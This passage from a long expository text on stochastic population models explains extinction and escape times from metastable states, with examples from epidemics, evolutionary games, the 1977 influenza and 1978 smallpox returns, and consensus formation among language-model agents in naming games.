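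where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the area under the bell curve to the left of a given value. In the model with a = 0.5 and N = 10,000, the threshold is at 5,000 and |S''(x_1)| is 0.4, which gives the following odds:

| Starting size | Reaches the upper level | Dies out early |
|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 26% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 5,100 | 74% | 26% |
| 5,300 | 97% | 3% |

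At exactly 5,000 the odds are about even, because births and deaths balance there and the first chance fluctuations determine which way the population goes. For finite N, the probability of each outcome differs from one half by at most a constant times (ln N)³/√N.

In the threshold model, a population of thousands can therefore be at serious risk of early extinction, whereas in the SIS model with R0 = 2 the risk is largely confined to the first few cases. At N = 10,000, the threshold-model populations that reach the upper level last about 10⁵⁸ lifetimes on average, while the others soon enter the absorbing state.

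How quickly this split appears depends on the slowest of three processes. Hou and colleagues cite a companion result by Zhou that, as N grows, the gap between the first two eigenvalues approaches the smallest of three rates: how fast a sparse population dies out, how fast the population moves away from the threshold, and how fast it returns to the upper level. With a = 0.5, these rates are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 per lifetime. Moving away from the threshold is the slowest, so deviations from the mixture eventually shrink by a factor of e every four lifetimes.

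## What escape times depend on and how they are estimated

In the SIS model, τ grows exponentially with N because demographic noise is the only disturbance, every host can meet every other host, and the rates never change. If one of these conditions fails, τ may grow much more slowly or stop growing with N.

### Environmental noise

Size protects a population less against environmental noise than against demographic noise, because environmental noise doesn't average out. Leigh found in 1981 that rapid environmental noise can make τ grow as a power of the population size instead of exponentially. Lande (1993) also derived power laws in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, for populations that grow exponentially up to a ceiling.

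Kamenev, Meerson and Shklovskii (2008), in *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment*, studied a logistic population that usually has about K individuals. Its rates are

λ_n = (n/2)·(c + r − r·n/K) and μ_n = (n/2)·(c − r + r·n/K).

Each individual gives birth or dies at a total rate of c, and a sparse population grows at rate r, which is much smaller than c. In a constant environment, τ grows as e^(rK/c). Kamenev and colleagues then let r fluctuate at random with variance v and correlation time t_c, which is roughly how long a good or bad spell lasts. If t_c is much shorter than the relaxation time 1/r, the noise matters only through the product g = v·t_c, and

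ln τ ≈ (r/g)·[(1 + 2z)/(2z)·ln(1 + 2z) − 1], with z = gK/c.

For small z this is close to rK/c, as in a constant environment. For large z, τ grows roughly as K^(r/g).

The power law follows from the most probable path to extinction. The growth rate suddenly drops from r to −r and stays there while the population shrinks from K to about c/g individuals, at which point demographic noise can drive it extinct. This decline takes a time of (1/r)·ln(gK/c). The probability that noise keeps the growth rate at −r for a time t is about e^(−(r²/g)·t), which for the full decline equals (gK/c)^(−r/g). The extinction time τ is proportional to the inverse of this probability, (gK/c)^(r/g). If the population is ten times as large, the decline must last longer by a fixed amount, which multiplies the extinction time by a fixed factor.

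If the environment changes slowly, with t_c much longer than 1/r, the exponent becomes

ln τ ≈ (rK/c) / (1 + 2vK/(rc)).

As K grows, this approaches r²/(2v), which doesn't depend on K. Escape then requires only a long spell in which the growth rate is close to zero, and no population size offers much protection against that.

The following values are for r = 0.1 and c = 1. The rapid noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation time of 1. The slow noise has a standard deviation of 0.016, but its spells last for thousands of time units. The entries leave out the factor in front of the exponential.

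| K | Constant environment | Rapid noise | Slow noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22,000 | 650 | 790 |
| 200 | 490 million | 25,000 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁴³ | 3.5 billion | 17 million |
| 10,000 | about 10⁴³⁴ | 6·10¹⁸ | 330 million |

With slow noise, raising K from 1,000 to 10,000 individuals lengthens τ by a factor of about 20, and no further increase in K could double it. The slow noise has a fortieth of the variance of the rapid noise, yet it is far more dangerous to large populations.

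The power law does not appear under a strong Allee effect. Levine and Meerson (2012), in *Impact of Colored Environmental Noise on the Extinction*, found that τ grows exponentially with population size under weak noise but does not depend on it under strong noise. A bad spell then only has to push the population below its threshold, a fixed fraction of its usual size, so the necessary length of the spell doesn't grow with K.

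These models all predict that environmental noise shortens the population's life, but that may not hold in general. *Impact of environmental colored noise in single-species population dynamics* (2017) reports disagreement over whether environmental fluctuations raise or lower extinction risk, and notes that the answer may depend on subtle details of the dynamics and on how long the fluctuations last.

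### Who can infect whom

In the contact process, hosts are linked in a network, and infection spreads only along the links. Each infected host recovers at rate 1 and infects each susceptible neighbour at rate β. If all N hosts are linked to one another and β = R0/N, this is the SIS model.

An infection on a finite network always dies out eventually. *Exponential rate for the contact process extinction time* (2018) gives a short proof that the mean extinction time τ is at most e^(N + 2βE), where E is the number of links. Whatever the starting state, there is a probability of at least e^(−N − 2βE) that, within one unit of time, every host recovers and no link transmits the infection. If the average number of links per host stays bounded, E grows at most in proportion to N, so τ can't grow faster than exponentially with N.

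But τ can grow far more slowly. Schapira and Valesin (2015) recount in *Extinction time for the contact process on general graphs* that if no host has more than d links and β is below a critical value that depends on d, the mean extinction time grows at most as ln N. A network's critical rate is the value of β above which an infection has a chance of lasting forever on an infinite version of the network. This rate is lower on a high-dimensional grid than on a line. When β is between these two rates, the infection dies out after a time of order ln N on a line of N hosts, but lasts for a time exponential in N on the grid with the same number of hosts.

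Above the critical rate of the line, the details of the network matter less. Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues proved in *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs* (2012) that τ then grows exponentially with N on all trees with a fixed upper limit on links per host. Schapira and Valesin extended this to every connected network, with the slightly weaker exponent N/(ln N)^κ for any κ above 1. They also proved that the extinction time divided by its mean approaches an exponential distribution, so the loss of memory found in well-mixed populations occurs in networks too.

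A star has one hub linked to n leaves, which have no other links. *The Contact Process on Periodic Trees* (Huang and Durrett, 2019) showed that an infection on a star lasts about e^(β²n) if β²n is large. While the hub is infected, it keeps about βn leaves infected if β is small. When the hub recovers, each infected leaf has a probability of about β of reinfecting it before recovering. The infection disappears only if none does, which has a probability of about (1 − β)^(βn), or e^(−β²n). With 10,000 leaves and β = 0.05, the exponent β²n is 25, so the hub is reinfected tens of billions of times before the infection dies out. With 400 leaves and the same β, the exponent is 1, and the infection soon dies out.

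Hubs, the few hosts with very many links, can sustain infections that would quickly vanish elsewhere. Mountford and colleagues proved that the extinction time grows exponentially with N for every positive β in random networks where the number of links per host follows a power law, which produces such hubs.

A long extinction time doesn't guarantee that many hosts stay infected. In *Phase transitions for contact processes on sparse random graphs*, Jahnel, Lüchtrath and Mönch (2025) constructed networks with few links per host on which the infection lasts longer than e^(N/(ln N)^κ), for some κ above 1, however small β is. But for small enough β, the share of infected hosts goes to zero as N grows. A single hub could have this effect if it has many neighbours but they make up a shrinking share of all hosts.

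### Why hubs can also shorten an infection

*Efficient weighted-ensemble network simulations of the SIS model of epidemics* (Korngut, Vilk and Assaf, 2024) reports that an infection dies out sooner when hosts have unequal numbers of links. This seems to contradict the result for stars because β stays the same there as the hub gains leaves, whereas Korngut and colleagues keep R0 the same. To do so, they lower β as the numbers of links become more unequal, since R0 gives more weight to hubs, which both catch and pass on more infections. When the standard deviation of the number of links is three times the mean, β is a tenth of its value in a network where all hosts have the same number.

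The infection then depends more on the hubs, and when hubs recover, their neighbours face less infection. Korngut and colleagues quote a formula for mild inequality in which, at R0 = 2, the barrier falls by 0.35 times the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. A ratio of 0.2 lowers the barrier from 0.193 to 0.179, which shortens an infection among 1,000 hosts by a factor of about a million.

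When some individuals have far more links than others, the mean and standard deviation of the number of links no longer determine τ. In simulations that kept both constant, infections died out sooner in networks with more hubs and a lower median number of links. Someone who knows only R0 and the average number of contacts may therefore misjudge τ by many orders of magnitude.

### How small changes in rates affect τ

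A small lasting change in a rate shifts the barrier slightly, but the exponent multiplies this shift by N. In the SIS model, the barrier ln R0 + 1/R0 − 1 has slope (R0 − 1)/R0². Near R0 = 2, lowering R0 by 0.1 reduces the barrier by about 0.025 and divides τ by roughly e^(0.025·N). The large-N formula gives the following values when R0 falls by 5 percent.

| N | R0 | Typical number infected | τ in infection durations |
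|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 → 1.9 | 50 → 47 | 120 million → 12 million |
| 1,000 | 1.2 → 1.14 | 167 → 123 | 15 million → 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 → 1.9 | 500 → 474 | 10⁸³ → 10⁷² |

In the last row, τ falls by a factor of about 60 billion, but the infection still outlasts any realistic time horizon. In the middle row, if each host stays infected for a week, the infection would disappear from the population after about 330 years on average instead of 290,000. A health authority that tracked only the number of infected hosts would see a modest improvement in all three cases.

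Dykman, Schwartz and Landsman (2008), in *Disease extinction in the presence of non-Gaussian noise*, calculated the effect of weak vaccination. In their version of the SIS model, hosts are also born and die, and vaccination reduces the supply of new susceptible hosts. Near R0 = 1, vaccinating a small average share p of newborns multiplies the extinction rate by

e^(N·p·(R0 − 1)/R0).

With N = 10,000 and R0 = 1.1, vaccinating 1 percent of newborns makes extinction about 9,000 times as fast.

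Dykman and colleagues assumed that vaccination comes in short pulses at random times, and found that the random timing speeds up extinction beyond the effect of the average dose. This happens because the infection dies out through a rare run of recoveries, and several pulses sometimes coincide with such a run. The logarithm of the additional speed-up grows with the square of the dose per pulse when pulses are weak, and exponentially with the dose when they are strong.

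Even a temporary change can have a large effect. Assaf and Meerson describe a logistic population in which crowding raises the death rate and all births stop for a time t, measured in mean lifetimes. Near the threshold, the catastrophe adds a probability of roughly

e^(−2B/(1 + e^t))

that the population dies out, where B is N times the barrier. Take B = 20, which corresponds to a population of about 360 when R0 is 1.1. One lifetime without births adds an extinction risk of about 2 in 100,000, and two lifetimes add almost 1 percent. A population that would otherwise survive for a very long time can therefore be in danger after a short interruption.

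### When no escape has occurred

Someone who doesn't know the rates can only watch the system and wait. The escape time from a quasi-stationary distribution is exponential, as Méléard and Villemonais prove, so the probability of seeing no escape during an observation time T is e^(−T/τ). This probability is below 5 percent if τ is less than T/ln 20. Since ln 20 is very close to 3, an observer who has seen no escape can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that

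τ ≥ T/3.

A thousand lifetimes without an escape thus show only that τ is at least about 330 lifetimes, even if its true value is 128 million. To show that τ is at least a million lifetimes, we would have to watch one population for three million lifetimes, or 3,000 independent copies of it for a thousand lifetimes each.

These data give no upper bound on τ. The probability of seeing no escape in time T, e^(−T/τ), keeps rising as τ increases and reaches 1 when τ is infinite, so an absorbing state fits the record best. A longer record without an escape raises the lower bound but cannot rule out an absorbing state, though a single escape would.

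The bound also assumes that the system has settled and that its rates stay constant. The overfished stock from the section on metastable states meets neither condition. After it has spent 250 years between 60 and 40 percent of its unfished level, the rule would give a mean escape time of at least 83 years, although only about 44 years remain.

A record without an extinction still shows how often the population grew or shrank from each size it visited. *Large deviations for metastable states of Markov processes with absorbing states* (Monthus, 2021) expresses the extinction rate in terms of such time averages over a long window. But the window may be too short to include the sizes near zero that matter for extinction. In a thousand lifetimes, the logistic population with R0 = 2 and N = 100 spends on average about 1/20 of a lifetime at exactly 20 individuals and about 1/2000 at exactly 10.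 An observer can therefore measure the rates near 50 well, but has to assume a model for the rates near zero.

### Extrapolating from small populations

A small population may die out soon enough for researchers to measure τ, so one way to estimate τ for larger populations is to measure it at several small N and extrapolate. If τ grew purely exponentially with N, a plot of ln τ against N would be a straight line.

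The SIS model with R0 = 2 shows how well this works. The large-N formula gives 53 infection durations for N = 20 and about 11,000 for N = 50. A straight line for ln τ through these two points predicts 4·10¹⁵ for N = 200, while the formula gives 2·10¹⁶. Measuring τ would instead give the exact values, about 68 and 12,000, and the line through those predicts about 2·10¹⁵, ten times too low.

The error comes mainly from the factor 1/√N in front of the exponential. Between N = 20 and N = 50, it makes ln τ rise less steeply than the barrier alone would, and the straight line continues this lower slope up to N = 200. Korngut and colleagues therefore fit the form

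τ ≈ A·N^α·e^(N·S),

where S is the barrier and A and α are constants. With α set to −1/2, the exact values for N = 20 and N = 50 predict about 1·10¹⁶ for N = 200, half the true value.

A correction of this kind can't help if a different kind of noise dominates in larger populations. In the column for rapid environmental noise above, extending a straight line through the values of ln τ at K = 100 and K = 200 gives a τ of about 10¹⁵⁹ at K = 10,000, whereas the formula gives 6·10¹⁸. Demographic noise still strongly affects the two small populations, so their escape times are a poor guide to the power law that applies to large ones.

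### Simulating a rare escape

If the rates are known but the network is too complicated for a formula, simulation is the remaining option. An ordinary simulation spends nearly all its time near the usual population size, so its running time grows exponentially with N. The Fleming-Viot method runs many copies and replaces those that die out, but it still depends on extinctions happening on their own. If τ is 128 million lifetimes, a thousand copies would produce one extinction every 128,000 lifetimes on average.

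Splitting algorithms instead make additional copies of runs that happen to come closer to extinction. Korngut and colleagues use one called the weighted ensemble method for SIS infections on networks:

1. Divide the possible states into two bins, one with more infected hosts than the usual level and one with fewer. Start m copies of the network in each bin and give each copy a weight of 1/(2m), so that the weights add up to 1.
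2. Run all copies independently with the Gillespie algorithm for a short time δ, which must be much longer than the time between two events and much shorter than τ.
3. Record the total weight of the copies in which the infection has died out.
4. If a surviving copy has reached a lower number of infected hosts than any copy before it, split the lowest bin at that number and fill the new bin with m copies of this one, dividing its weight among them.
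5. In every other bin with fewer than m copies, split the heaviest copies in two and halve their weights until there are m. In bins with more than m, merge randomly chosen light copies and add up their weights.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. The estimate of τ is δ divided by the average weight that died out per round.

The weights correct for the deliberate oversampling of small infections. If the total weight of the copies that die out averages 10⁻¹² per round of length 1, then τ is about 10¹², even though no copy has run for nearly that long. Korngut and colleagues typically used 70 rounds of length 1 or less, with 500 to 1,000 copies per bin. Their results agreed with those of ordinary simulations when the population was small enough to use both methods.

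The weighted ensemble's running time grew only in proportion to N, which made it possible to simulate networks of 100,000 hosts. If both methods take equally long for 1,000 hosts, the weighted ensemble is about 10,000 times as fast for 10,000 hosts.

The bins have to measure the system's progress along its escape route. For an infection, the number of infected hosts is an obvious choice. If a system has several ways out, bins that measure progress towards one exit may cause the algorithm to undersample a more likely one.

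### Exits that the model leaves out

No formula or simulation can find an exit that the model doesn't contain. If a population can leave a state in two independent ways, the escape rates add up:

1/τ = 1/τ_1 + 1/τ_2.

The result is always shorter than either time alone. Suppose the logistic population with R0 = 2 lives in a pond that has a one-in-a-million chance per lifetime of drying up. The population then survives for the following times on average:

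| N | Without drying up | With drying up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 12,000 lifetimes | about 12,000 lifetimes |
| 100 | 128 million lifetimes | 990,000 lifetimes |
| 200 | 2·10¹⁶ lifetimes | 1 million lifetimes |

Experiments with 50 individuals would not reveal that the pond can dry up, because the population nearly always dies out first. With 200 individuals, the pond drying up causes almost every extinction, and a model that leaves this out overestimates τ by a factor of 20 billion.

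Even if all the rates in a model are correct, the τ calculated from it is therefore only an upper limit, because an exit the model omits can only shorten the escape time. For an absorbing state, the calculated τ is infinite, but a single omitted exit, such as the reintroduction of a lost species, makes the actual τ finite.

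## Mutation, immigration and reintroduction: how an absorbing state becomes a metastable one

Mutation and immigration can both let a population leave a state that would otherwise be absorbing. If the rate of leaving is tiny, a model that sets it to zero will predict the next thousand generations almost exactly but get the long run completely wrong.

### Mutation in the Moran model

Suppose that each individual in a Moran population can also change type, at rate u per generation. A uniform population of N individuals then produces N·u mutants per generation. Most of their lines die out, but each takes over with the fixation probability ρ of a single mutant, for which the section on absorbing states gave the formula. The other type therefore takes over at the rate

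N·u·ρ per generation,

and the mean stay is 1/(N·u·ρ) generations. This stay includes the short interruptions by mutants that fail.

In the neutral case ρ is 1/N, so N cancels and the stay lasts 1/u generations. A larger population produces more mutants, but each has a proportionally smaller chance. Selection upsets this balance, as the values for N = 100 and u = 10⁻⁴ show:

| Situation of a single mutant | Chance ρ that it takes over | Mean stay of the residents |
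|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fit as the residents | 9% | 1,100 generations |
| Neutral | 1% | 10,000 generations |
| Residents 1.1 times as fit as the mutant | 7 in a million | 14 million generations |
| Coordination game, a = d = 2 and b = c = 1 | 2.2 in a billion | 46 billion generations |

The last row uses Antal and Scheuring's exact formula. For bacteria that divide once an hour, 46 billion generations is about 5 million years. Doubling N to 200 lengthens the stay in the coordination game to about 8·10¹⁷ generations but leaves the neutral stay at 10,000.

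In the coordination game, a uniform population is now clearly metastable. A new mutant appears every 100 generations, and its line lasts between one and two generations on average, so the population returns to uniformity tens of billions of times as fast as it escapes for good. As in the four-state chain with crossings in both directions, one of the two zero eigenvalues becomes minus the sum of the two escape rates, here about −4·10⁻¹¹ per generation.

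The formula N·u·ρ assumes that each mutant's line dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears. This usually holds in the neutral case with N = 100, where a line takes about five generations on average to do one or the other. In a neutral population of a million with the same u, a hundred new mutants appear every generation, so the population is hardly ever uniform.

In the coexistence game with payoffs of 1 and 2, a mutant's line can last far longer. About half of all mutants establish themselves, so with N = 100 and u = 10⁻⁴ a uniform population turns into a mixture after about 200 generations. The mixture then lasts about 17 million generations, so the population is mixed about 99.999 percent of the time. Without mutation, the population would eventually become uniform and stay that way. Mutation means the uniform states are no longer absorbing, but it doesn't make them long-lived.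 They would last as long as the mixture only if u were about 10⁻⁹.

### Jumps between uniform populations

When mutations are rare enough, the details of each takeover no longer matter for where the population spends its time. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, used this to replace the full model with a much smaller chain. They consider a population with K strategies in which, without mutation, every uniform population is absorbing and every mixture is transient. They then add mutation in such a way that the process can reach every state from every other, and they make three further assumptions:

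- In a population where everyone plays i, a single j-mutant appears with a probability close to m_ij·u per step, where m_ij is a constant that may be zero.
- The probability that two or more mutants appear at once shrinks faster than u.
- The chain described next has only one stationary distribution.

This chain has one state for each uniform population. It jumps from "all i" to "all j" with a probability proportional to

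m_ij·ρ_ij,

where ρ_ij is the probability that a single j-mutant takes over a population of i-players. Fudenberg and Imhof prove that, as u goes to zero, the share of time that the full process spends in each uniform population approaches the stationary distribution of this small chain. For three strategies and 50 players, three states thus replace 1,326.

The proof samples the full process only when the population is uniform. Between two such moments there is usually no mutation, and sometimes one. As u goes to 0, the probability that "all j" follows "all i", divided by u, therefore approaches m_ij·ρ_ij. The share of time the process spends in mixed populations also goes to 0, so leaving them out does not change the limit.

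With two types and equal mutation rates, the population spends a fraction ρ_21/(ρ_12 + ρ_21) of its time as all type 1. If type 1 is 1.1 times as fit as type 2 and N is 100, the population is all type 1 for about 12,500 times as long as it is all type 2.

With three strategies, the mutation rates themselves can decide the outcome. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example in which each strategy is the best reply to itself. Players of strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2.5 and 4 when they meet their own kind. In the limit of rare mutation, the population divides its time as follows:

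| Population and mutation rates | All 1 | All 2 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10, equal rates | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| N = 50, equal rates | 8.2% | almost 0 | 91.8% |
| N = 10, players of 2 mutate a hundredth as often | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| N = 50, players of 2 mutate a hundredth as often | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

In the small population, strategy 2 goes from rarest to most common, although its payoffs are the same, because its players make fewer mistakes. So a modeller who knows only that all mutation rates are tiny can't tell where the population will spend its time. If players of strategy 2 never mutated, "all 2" would still be absorbing, and the population would stay there once it arrived. The small chain can have at most one such state. McAvoy's (2015) *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”* gives another proof and extends the result to some processes in which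 not every state can be reached from every other.

### Stochastic stability

A single mutant can't start a takeover if individuals choose the best reply instead of copying others. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied populations in which strategies spread according to their current success and mutations keep disturbing the process. Young developed a related model the same year. In such models, a population usually needs several simultaneous mutations to leave a uniform state, and the number required determines how long that state lasts.

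Suppose ten people choose between two conventions. Someone who follows A earns 3 against another A and nothing against a B, while someone who follows B earns 2 against anyone. A is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of the population follow it. In each period, everyone switches to the convention that paid better in the previous one, but each person makes the opposite choice by mistake with probability u. To leave "all A", at least four people must make a mistake in the same period. To leave "all B", at least seven must do so. For small u, the mean stays are therefore proportional to u⁻⁴ and u⁻⁷:

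| Error probability u | "All A" lasts | "All B" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500,000 periods | 860 billion periods |
| 0.001 | 4.8 billion periods | 8·10¹⁸ periods |

As u goes to zero, stays in "all B" become arbitrarily long relative to stays in "all A", so the share of time spent in "all B" approaches 1. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run share of the time does not go to zero in this limit. Both conventions would be absorbing without mistakes, but with rare mistakes only "all B" is stochastically stable, even though everyone would have a higher payoff under "all A". B is the risk-dominant convention, meaning that it has the higher expected payoff for someone who expects half of the others to follow each convention.

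Stochastic stability ranks metastable states by how hard they are to leave and to reach. The stochastically stable convention isn't absorbing, since seven mistakes are enough to end it.

### The objection from waiting times

A population that starts with "all A" can reach the convention that the theory selects only after four simultaneous mistakes. With one period a day and u = 0.01, that takes about 1,400 years. Lowering u to 0.001 makes the selection sharper but lengthens the wait to about 13 million years. Larger populations wait much longer. Among a hundred people, at least 34 must make a mistake together, which takes about 3·10⁴¹ periods even with u = 0.01. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, recounts that Ellison raised the long wait as an objection in 1993. With waits this long, the convention a population starts with matters more on any human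 timescale than which one is stochastically stable.

The objection is much weaker if change can happen in small steps. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) uses two measures. The radius of a convention is the smallest number of mutations that can dislodge it. The coradius is the number needed to reach it from the least favourable starting point. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the convention is the one that prevails in the long run, and the expected wait to reach it is at most of order u^(−coradius). In the example, "all B" has a radius of seven and a coradius of four.

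If the population can settle in intermediate states, Ellison subtracts their radii from the number of mutations the path requires. Suppose a change needs six mutations, but after three of them the population can settle in a state that takes another three to leave. The wait is then of order u⁻³ instead of u⁻⁶, because the six mutations no longer have to happen at once. If u is 0.01, that is a million periods instead of a trillion.

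Local interaction can shorten the wait further. In an example that Fudenberg and Imhof take from Ellison, an odd number of players stand in a circle, and each chooses the best reply to two neighbours. The risk-dominant convention is a player's best reply if at least one neighbour follows it, so a single mutant can convert the whole circle. With 101 players, this takes 100 periods. Once everyone follows the risk-dominant convention, a single mutant has no lasting effect.

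Another objection is to the assumption that everyone makes mistakes equally often. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996, as Norman recounts, that a suitable choice of mutation rates can select any strict equilibrium, a state in which anyone who changed strategy alone would do worse. In the ten-person example, suppose followers of B make mistakes with probability u but followers of A only with probability u². The four mistakes needed to leave "all A" then have a probability of order u⁸, while the seven needed to leave "all B" have a probability of order u⁷. "All A" becomes the stochastically stable convention, even though it still takes fewer mistakes to leave.

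Norman therefore works with the probabilities of whole paths instead of counting mutations. He assigns each transition of probability p a length of −ln p, so the most probable escape route is the shortest path through a network. He finds that the most probable route still passes through intermediate states when mutation rates differ, provided that "intermediate" is defined by these probabilities.

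### Infections that arrive from outside

In the SIS model, the state without infections stops being absorbing if infected visitors arrive at a small import rate ι. For R0 above 1, the branching process gives each visitor a chance of 1 − 1/R0 of starting a lasting infection, so the population leaves the empty state for good, or at least for a very long time, at the rate

ι·(1 − 1/R0).

For R0 = 2 and N = 100, the chance is 0.489 according to the exact formula, close to the 0.5 of the branching process. Once established, the infection lasts 128 million infection durations on average. How much of the time the population is free of the disease therefore depends strongly on the import rate:

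| Imports | Mean disease-free spell, in infection durations | Long-run share of time without lasting infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 100% |
| One per billion durations | 2 billion | 94% |
| One per million durations | 2 million | 1.6% |
| One per thousand durations | 2,000 | 0.0016% |

If each infection lasts a week, a million infections back to back would last about 19,000 years. A model that ignores one visitor every 19,000 years predicts that the population is almost always free of the disease in the long run, but it would actually be infected more than 98 percent of the time. A health authority planning for the next ten years could still safely ignore such a visitor.

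With R0 below 1, imports have a much smaller effect. They still stop the empty state from being absorbing, but the population always returns to it quickly. A visitor may infect a few hosts before the outbreak ends. At R0 = 0.5 and one import per thousand durations, an outbreak lasts about 1.4 durations on average, so the population is free of infection about 99.9 percent of the time.

The same question comes up in genetics. In *Mathematical modeling of evolution of horizontally transferred genes*, Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin model a gene that microbes can either inherit or acquire from other microbes. In an earlier model by Berg and Kurland, the gene never re-entered the population, so zero carriers was an absorbing state and the population was certain to lose the gene. Novozhilov and colleagues add an invasion rate, at which cells acquire the gene from outside. They argue that whether to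 include this rate depends on how the mean time to extinction compares with the mean time until a new carrier appears.

They also derive the long-run distribution for large populations. If the gene has no advantage and doesn't spread between cells within the population, the density at a share x of carriers is proportional to

x^(r−1)·(1 − x)^(q−1).

Here r is N times the rate at which a cell without the gene acquires it from outside, and q is N times the rate at which mutation disables the gene. If r is below 1, the density peaks at x = 0, so the population still spends much of its time near the former absorbing state. If r is above 1, that peak disappears. The neutral Moran model with mutation has the same distribution with r = q = N·u. At N·u = 1, every mix of the two types is equally likely.

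### Influenza in 1977 and smallpox in 1978

Two diseases have returned after apparently leaving the human population. The H1N1 influenza viruses that circulated in the first half of the twentieth century descended from the 1918 pandemic virus. In 1957 a new subtype, H2N2, displaced this lineage, and for almost twenty years laboratories found no sign of the old lineage spreading among people. It reappeared in China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union later that year, and spread around the world. It mainly infected people under about 25, most of whom had never encountered it.

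Nakajima, Desselberger and Palese reported in 1978 that the returning virus was genetically very similar to strains from 1950. Influenza viruses accumulate mutations as they spread, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed since 1950 would have changed much more. Someone had most likely kept it in a freezer. It may have escaped in a laboratory accident or through a vaccine trial, but nobody has established which. The lineage then circulated until 2009, when another H1N1 virus displaced it.

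Smallpox returned on a smaller scale. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with it. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from there, but how it reached her remains disputed. She died in September. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived, and there were no further cases.

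In both cases the number of infected people was zero and the virus came back from storage, so the import rate was positive. The outcomes differed because of the other factor, the chance that an introduced case starts a lasting epidemic. In 1977, the influenza virus could spread because a generation had no immunity to it. In Birmingham, health workers traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's contacts, which kept the average number of new infections per case below 1.

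The influenza case also shows why a constant exit rate can be a poor assumption. Shortly after 1957, most people had some immunity to H1N1, so an escaped virus would have spread less easily. By 1977, two decades of births had added people without immunity, which made an escaped virus more likely to spread. Unlike an ordinary metastable state, such a state becomes easier to leave the longer it lasts. The end of routine smallpox vaccination has had a similar effect, since far fewer people are immune today than in 1978.

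By early 1977, H1N1 had been absent for almost twenty years. Even assuming a constant exit rate, the rule τ ≥ T/3 from the previous section would have given a lower bound of only about seven years on the mean stay in that state. For smallpox, the 48 years since the Birmingham outbreak give a lower bound of only 16 years.

### Where the boundary of the system runs

In a model that counts only infected people, H1N1 was extinct in 1960, but in one that also counts frozen viruses, it was not. With nobody infected but some samples stored, the virus could return to circulation, and it did in 1977. Only a state with nobody infected and nothing stored could be absorbing.

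The same applies to places. Take two towns with 100 hosts each and R0 = 2, where an infected town sends the other an infected visitor once every 1,000 infection durations on average. If one town becomes free of the disease, the other reinfects it after about 2,000 durations. Each town's disease-free state is therefore temporary as long as the disease survives in the other. Both towns become disease-free only if the infection in the second dies out before the first is reinfected, and it takes about 4 trillion durations on average for this to happen. If no visitors come from anywhere else, that joint state is absorbing. A reinfection counts as an import from outside if the system is defined as one town, and as a transition within the system if it is defined as both.

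A wider boundary can therefore show that an apparently absorbing state is metastable. It can also identify a smaller set of states that is absorbing, but only if it includes every source of reintroduction. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the remaining smallpox virus. In 2014, workers at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room, some of which still contained live virus. Even if every sample were destroyed, smallpox could return, because researchers have published the virus's genome. In 2005, American researchers rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from gene sequences recovered from preserved tissue. With every smallpox sample destroyed, the absence of the disease would be absorbing only in a model that leaves out the ability to make the virus again.

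## Agreement among AI agents and training on AI output as population processes

A word can spread through a population much as a gene or an infection does. If AI agents pick up words from one another, the agents are the individuals, the words are the types, and full agreement corresponds to fixation. If developers train a language model on text from an earlier model, the texts are the individuals, and fixation means only one text is left. Researchers have modelled both processes and tested them on real language models. Whether the end state is absorbing depends on the rates close to it, which few of these experiments measure.

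### Tanaka's model of agreement by chance

In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to use the same word for an object, without seeing the rest of the population. The agents in recent experiments are large language models, which generate text by repeatedly drawing the next piece of it from a list of probabilities. To explain why such agents end up agreeing even when none of them prefers any word, Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, proposed a model with N agents and K words. Each agent has a probability for every word, and each interaction has three steps:

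1. Chance picks a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker draws m words from its own probabilities.
3. The listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards what it has heard.

If x is the listener's list of probabilities and y the share of each word in the message, the update rule is

x' = (1 − α)·x + α·y.

With two words and α = 0.2, an undecided listener that hears A once raises its probability of saying A from 50 to 60 percent. That makes it more likely to say A to others, so an accidental choice can spread. If speakers transmitted their full list of probabilities instead of a single sampled word, a population of undecided agents would stay undecided forever.

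Tanaka measures agreement by U, the sum of the squared average probabilities in the population. U is 1/K when everyone is undecided and 1 at full agreement. If the agents remain similar to one another, U follows approximately

dU/dt = [α²/(mN²)]·(1 − U),

where t counts interactions. The time to consensus therefore grows as mN²/α². With three words, 24 agents, m = 1 and α = 0.5, U reaches 0.9 after about 4,400 interactions, and twice as many agents need four times as long. At α = 1 and m = 1 each listener simply copies the speaker. The model is then the neutral voter model, whose consensus time grows as N², like the fixation time in the neutral Moran model.

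Tanaka tested these predictions on populations of 2 to 32 agents that ran on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents chose among three made-up words and remembered the last ten words they had heard. As predicted, the early growth of U fell roughly as 1/N² and the time until U reached 0.9 rose roughly as N². The second result is weaker evidence because each population size had five runs, each run stopped after 30N interactions, and the averages include only runs that ended above 0.9. The predicted time grows faster than the length of the runs, so the averages are more likely to exclude slow runs in larger populations.

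A slight preference for one word changes the outcome in large populations. Suppose that it multiplies the odds of saying that word by e^h. Starting from an even split between two words, the preferred one wins with a probability of about

1/(1 + e^(−mNh/α)).

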